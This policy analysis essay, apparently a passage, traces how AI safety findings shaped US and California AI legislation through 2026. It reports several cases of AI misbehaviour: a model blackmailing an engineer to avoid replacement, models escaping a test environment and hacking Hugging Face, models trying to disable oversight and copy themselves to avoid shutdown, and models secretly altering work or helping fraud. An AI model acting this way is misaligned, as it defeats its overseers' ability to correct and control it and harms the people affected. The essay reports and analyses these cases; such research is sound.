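Newsom gave no evidence that Californians would react this way. Even if they did, he could have asked for a second law to cover smaller models, since the first would not have made those models more dangerous. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz also attacked Newsom's preference for judging AI by how people use it, arguing that once a developer has built an unsafe system, the state has no way to enforce rules about its use.

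The veto message also contains a hint of ordinary reassurance. Newsom mentioned that the federal government's AI Safety Institute was writing guidance on national security risks and that state agencies were studying threats to California's infrastructure, both public signs that somebody was handling the problem. But he did not conclude that the risk was low. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that the state might well have to act without Congress. He apparently still wanted restraint, so his veto is poor evidence for steps 2 and 3.

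Newsom had other possible motives for the veto. He complained that the bill would apply strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, and he feared for innovation in a state that was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had spent a year in what KQED called "a pitched battle" with prominent figures in the industry. A year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which also concentrates on developers of the most advanced models, which suggests that narrow coverage was not his decisive objection to SB 1047.

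Anyone can make Newsom's argument against any partial measure. For example, a campaigner for a ban could say that transparency rules will leave people too comfortable. The AI Policy Institute's poll, in which compulsory standards drew voters away from a ban, gives that claim some support. But SB 1047's defeat did not calm the bill's supporters. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that it had inspired a national movement that was "just getting started".

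### When voluntary practice becomes law

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a voluntary safety practice leading to a law. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI then began to require developers to write and publish such frameworks. Anthropic says it intended the policy partly to encourage such rules.

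The company has an interest in taking credit, but Williams and Freund also describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these laws. The frameworks gave legislators a model to copy and showed that companies could operate under it. DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs seems to have worked in a similar way. Nobody can tell whether California would have passed a different law, or none, without the frameworks.

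The laws that grew out of company practice are mild. They mostly require developers to explain how they manage risk, whereas SB 1047 would have required companies to submit safety plans to the attorney general and keep the ability to shut down their models. If the findings of Dana and Nadler and of Malhotra, Monin and Tomz apply to AI, safety frameworks may have helped transparency laws pass and made stronger laws seem less necessary.

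A transparency law also leaves companies free to change what they promise. California's SB 53 made the existing practice of publishing a framework compulsory, but it did not require the most demanding promise in Anthropic's framework, a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment after the law passed, and it publishes a separate document to meet its legal obligations.

Some Republicans in Congress favor a similar approach. Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. He proposed that the industry start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, with consequences for companies that broke the rules. Congress, he said, could then "codify some of them". After the White House meeting he suggested a certification scheme, perhaps like the international standards for quality management. Tillis sees self-regulation as a step toward legislation,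 but his plan would let the industry decide which rules Congress starts from.

The government's voluntary testing evidently did not satisfy Senator Josh Hawley. He was glad that the Trump administration was already testing some models informally, but wanted to "put a little more process around it" to ensure that it continued. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would do this through the Energy Department, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the two pressed congressional leaders for a vote. On the day of the White House meeting, Hawley published an article calling for compulsory tests before release.

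In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs full access to the framework while it writes its own rules. If the details remain secret, members of Congress know only that some kind of review exists, which might reassure them but gives them little to turn into law.

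Some of the Democrats' plans for 2027 resemble the companies' public promises in the accord. Van Hollen and Trahan both want to make independent evaluation compulsory. Companies that have promised to let outsiders evaluate them will find it harder to argue that such a rule is unworkable, as long as they keep the promise. Hickenlooper asked the Senate to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Representative Ro Khanna has proposed one that would last until federal safeguards exist. A ban goes much further than the accord, so companies could support compulsory evaluation and still cite the accord as an argument against the ban.

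## Safety findings and disclosures that raised alarm

Safety researchers also publish bad news about AI, and supporters of restraint have often cited it to politicians. If bad news raises political pressure more than good news lowers it, safety work as a whole makes laws more likely to pass, and *q* is negative. For supporters of restraint, as for opponents of regulation, a finding that changed someone's position is better evidence than one that supported a view they already held.

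### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test of its new model, Claude Opus 4. In a fictional scenario, the model received information that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if it was replaced. Anthropic later reported that other companies' models sometimes behaved similarly.

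Dario Amodei used the result in a political argument within weeks. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he described the test in a New York Times essay on 5 June. The essay urged Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies and to reject a ten-year freeze on state regulation, which was proposed in a bill backed by President Trump. Congress removed the freeze, but many other people had opposed it too. Amodei was also asking for rules his company could easily meet, since it already published much of what they would require.

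thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, recounts how the test came up at a House hearing that June. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because companies publish this kind of research, and suggested that safety testing might reduce the risk. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." He had heard the alarming result and the reassurance together, and the alarming result evidently made the stronger impression. But the trail stops there. Dunn went on to ask another witness what mistakes Congress might make, and the witness warned about weak export controls and too much regulation.

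The clearest link between these findings and a law is in California. *SB 53* (2025), a background paper by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 2025 hearing, lists the blackmail test as evidence that AI might escape human control. It calls the test "even more troubling" than its other examples, which include a model that cheated at chess by hacking its opponent. The committee's staff noted that all of this behavior occurred in research settings and that experts disagreed about how much danger it showed.

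The same paper traces SB 53 to a different source, the working group on advanced AI that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. The bill was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. California State Senator Wiener's press release also credits the group and adds that the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. Wiener would almost certainly have proposed something similar without the blackmail test.

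The blackmail result didn't stop legislators from weakening the bill either, though members of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had it in front of them both times they considered the bill. By the second time, in September, the sponsors had dropped compulsory independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff explained that these changes addressed opponents' concerns.

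Ideas from alignment research had also reached Congress by then. Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act counts "scheming behavior" and loss of control as incidents that a federal programme should deal with. Alignment researchers say a model is "scheming" when it secretly pursues goals its developer does not share. A year after introducing the bill, the senators were still asking for a vote.

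### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The finding concerned the model's capabilities rather than its alignment, but the evaluators who produce such findings are part of the same safety effort.

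According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Congress had paid little attention to AI since a series of closed briefings in 2023 and 2024, until it heard about Mythos. Anthropic lost sales by refusing to sell the model because it was too powerful, which may have made the warning more believable. Williams and Freund had suggested that an actual pause by the company could have a similar effect. A sceptic could reply that the refusal was also good advertising.

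The White House is a better test than Congress because Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety and opposed new rules. On 2 June he signed an order that let companies submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land (2026) links the order to concern about Mythos in Washington and Brussels, and notes that it closely resembles the requirement Trump had abolished.

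The new review was voluntary, however. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft, which the White House scrapped in May, had proposed 90 days of compulsory testing. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Alarm about Mythos probably prompted the administration to act, but it did not lead to binding requirements for the companies.

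Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further when the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic. The company had to take its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Representative Ted Lieu writes that officials had concluded the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier and publicised those safeguards, including one that sent some requests to a weaker model. This was the opposite of the reassurance effect, because officials examined a visible safety measure and found it inadequate.

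This was the strongest restraint to follow any of these findings, but it affected a single company and concerned hacking, not loss of control. It is also unclear whether officials relied on Anthropic's research or on their own tests. People who wanted more regulation also criticized the directive. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators demanded that the administration explain its standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, warns that such unpredictable treatment could push customers towards Chinese models.

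### OpenAI's disclosures and the kill-switch bill

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Anthropic and Meta soon reported escapes of their own. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI later published more cases, and by mid-October Fortune had counted 19, most from May or June.

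OpenAI published its first disclosure on a Tuesday, according to CFO Dive, and Representatives Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, says the bill addresses both OpenAI's incident and the problem of Anthropic's hacking-capable models. Two days is very little time to write a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party, so OpenAI's disclosure probably influenced the bill's timing and publicity more than its contents.

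A representative of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, also supported the bill, citing controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, another supporter, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expected the bill to help American AI accelerate. Alarm can therefore increase support for a safety law among people who want faster development and might never support a pause.

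The disclosures also changed what companies did and asked for. A source told Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident had changed how the leading companies thought about building larger models safely. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra. In September, after more of its agents had misbehaved, the company called for mandatory national safety requirements, as Rozen reports. Democrats led the demands for new rules in Congress, and a smaller number of Republicans, including Ted Cruz, joined them.

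Anthropic responded differently that August, arguing that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is an unusually direct example of a company using safety work to argue against restraint, though it did not end the calls for a pause.

### Senator Sanders's demand for a ban

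On 10 August, Sanders (2026), an independent senator from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development. He cited the escapes that all three companies had reported, the first use of AI to create new viruses, and a call by leading AI scientists for a way to halt development if necessary. He also quoted promises Meta and OpenAI had each made in 2025 to stop development if a model became too dangerous, and a similar promise Anthropic had made in 2023. Sanders told the companies to "stand by your words" or face action by the Senate.

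Companies' promises therefore increased the pressure in this case. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz had found that support for strict laws fell when they asked participants to suppose that companies were carrying out their voluntary measures. Sanders thought the AI companies were not carrying theirs out, so the promises became evidence against them. Anthropic had already dropped its pause commitment by then, but people could still quote the old wording. A promise may reassure people until they stop trusting it, and then embarrass the company.

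On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Sanders), again relied on the summer's incidents and the companies' promises. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he and his allies presented the bill on 23 September.

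Sanders had wanted drastic limits before any of these incidents. In March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on safety, jobs and electricity bills. The bill's findings quote warnings by industry leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but do not mention a safety test. The disclosures probably didn't persuade Sanders that AI needed limits, but they gave him a more specific complaint, and his main target moved from data centres to AI systems that people can't control.

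TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) points out that earlier calls for a halt had achieved little or nothing. The ban had not passed by early December and had too little support for Sanders to pass it.

### Resignations and warnings by employees

Some warnings can come only from people inside a company. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders could not see how the company divided its staff and computing power. Several other safety researchers left OpenAI that year.

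A Senate subcommittee invited former employees of AI companies to testify that September. Blumenthal said he hoped the hearing would give his colleagues a sense of urgency, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. He also said several proposals were ready to become law, and singled out those on election security and deepfakes. The resignations had helped insiders get a hearing, but Congress passed no law on the risks they described.

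A new round of departures and warnings in February 2026 had even less effect. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the subject obsessed the technology industry but "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". OpenAI had just closed a team responsible for making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone.

Employees' warnings drew a very different response in September. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, other current and former staff there and at OpenAI also warned of a threat to human existence. One researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that concern was greater among more senior employees, and that the field had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Solender reports that several new bipartisan efforts began within a week, including a House caucus that planned to work on a federal framework. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that recent hacking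 by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Mythos and the summer's disclosures had made the warnings easier to believe. The number of employees who spoke at once and the approaching election may also have helped. If the first explanation is right, safety findings that have no immediate effect can still prepare people to take later warnings seriously.

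On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). They asked for compulsory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. They did not ask for a pause, although MIRI's Malo Bourgon signed the letter.

The signatories acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but said this would "continue to fall short" without binding standards. Visible progress did not weaken the demand for restraint, at least among the signatories. But most of them were campaigners who had long asked for regulation, and at least three of the organisations had helped sponsor SB 1047 or SB 53. Less committed people might have reacted differently to the same progress. The last trace of the letter is in the Senate negotiations on a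 federal bill, which had stalled by the end of the month.

In November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that nobody could safely release their companies' strongest models. More than two dozen people described the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that four senators responded by the next day. Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year, and Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to act. Only Sanders asked for a pause. Three of the four had already supported strong AI rules, so the report seems to have made their demands more urgent without changing them much. It also supports the argument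 for having worried people inside AI companies, since outsiders could not have started this debate.

### How much of the alarm became law

California and New York both passed laws on catastrophic AI risk before the alarms of 2026. The California legislature approved SB 53 in September 2025, by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). New York became the second state with such a law when it enacted the RAISE Act, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as closely matching California's rules. New York also added an enforcement office funded by fees on developers (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*).

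By early December, the alarms of 2026 had led to much less binding restraint than demand for it. The federal government had a voluntary review scheme and had taken two of Anthropic's models offline, but Congress had not enacted the kill switch, the federal tests or the ban. The cases are therefore good evidence that bad news can increase demands for restraint, but weak evidence that governments then do more.

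It may be too early to judge the disclosures' effect. SB 53 became law a year after the veto that led to it, and by December 2026 less than five months had passed since OpenAI's first disclosure. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January with several AI bills planned. If one of these bills passes, it will be hard to say how much the disclosures contributed, because many of its supporters already wanted a law.

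### A published failure followed by a fix

All of these cases are consistent with the view that alignment successes reassure politicians, because the politicians were reacting to problems. The blackmail experiments are more informative because Anthropic later published a success on the same problem.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct the behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

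| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A set nearly three times as large, with reasons | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The last method is the most encouraging because its examples, in which the model gives people advice, were very unlike the tests. The model's improvement therefore probably reflects something more general than learning to pass one test, which may leave a model behaving badly elsewhere. This model also did better than the others on a broader automated audit.

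Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to the test could hide a problem without solving it. Such training lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained two released models this way, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Leike had reported that harmful behaviour by Anthropic's agents fell to essentially zero in tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, but for Sonnet 4.5 at least, that result overstated the improvement.

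Journalists reported the fix differently. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* said the problem "is now considered solved", because every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly. Haiku 4.5 was one of the two models trained on situations like the test, so its score was weak evidence of a general solution. The Jerusalem Post reported the same scores but added that Anthropic regarded the training as a necessary step but not a complete solution. A legislator who read only the heise article could easily have been falsely reassured.

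*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the progress on blackmail but describes four other kinds of misconduct by models from several companies, including secretly altering work and helping a user to commit fraud. The scenarios were again fictional, and the researchers had searched deliberately for failures, so the rates they found do not show how often such misconduct happens in ordinary use. But the results do show that fixing one well-known failure does not fix misalignment in general.

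The political effect of the fix is unknown. Anthropic published it in May 2026, eight months after California passed SB 53 and too late to affect that law. After OpenAI's first disclosure about ten weeks later, politicians had real incidents to cite instead of fictional ones. Nobody appears to have asked Dunn or the California legislators whether the fix changed their minds.

A company that first admits a failure may seem more honest, which would make its later fix more reassuring than good news alone. But people who heard about the blackmail may never hear about the fix, because a threatening AI is a better story than an improved training method. If they hear about both, the bad news may have the stronger effect, though in the survey on AI and the environment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, bad news raised support for regulation by only about one point more than good news lowered it, a difference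 far too small to rule out chance. An experiment on alignment news could settle this by including a group that reads about a failure and then its fix.

### Which findings become public

Companies decide what their safety teams study and how much they publish. A company that builds a deceptive model to learn how deception arises might give legislators a reason to regulate it, so companies have some incentive to avoid such research. That incentive depends on what a company expects to find. If its researchers tried hard to produce deception and failed, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than people feared, and the company would want to publish it.

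Anthropic's openness about blackmail is a poor guide to how open other companies are, because Anthropic supported SB 53 and has built its reputation on warning about AI. The signatories of the September letter to the Senate complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models. If they are right, there is more alarming evidence than the public has seen.

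SB 53 removes one reason for developers to avoid this kind of research. They must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their control, but not when this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A company can therefore repeat the blackmail experiment without creating a reportable incident.

The same law may also keep some alarming information from voters. It exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, along with companies' assessments of the risk from using their models internally. From 2027 the state will give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that does not identify companies. Officials could act on an early warning in the summary, but campaigners would have less detail than they had after OpenAI's public disclosures.

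News coverage adds another bias. Mythos and the Hugging Face incident are easy to remember because they led to headlines and bills, while the warnings of February 2026 were mostly forgotten. Reassurance is even harder to notice, because legislators who stop worrying rarely announce it. Counting the known cases would therefore exaggerate how often safety work raises alarm compared with how often it reassures.

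Safety teams also deserve only part of the credit for the alarms. Safety work added most to political pressure where the company could otherwise have kept the danger secret. Outsiders could not have known how well Mythos Preview could hack before Anthropic told them. But when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have exposed the attack itself. Sanders's office says that OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover that its agents had broken their restrictions.
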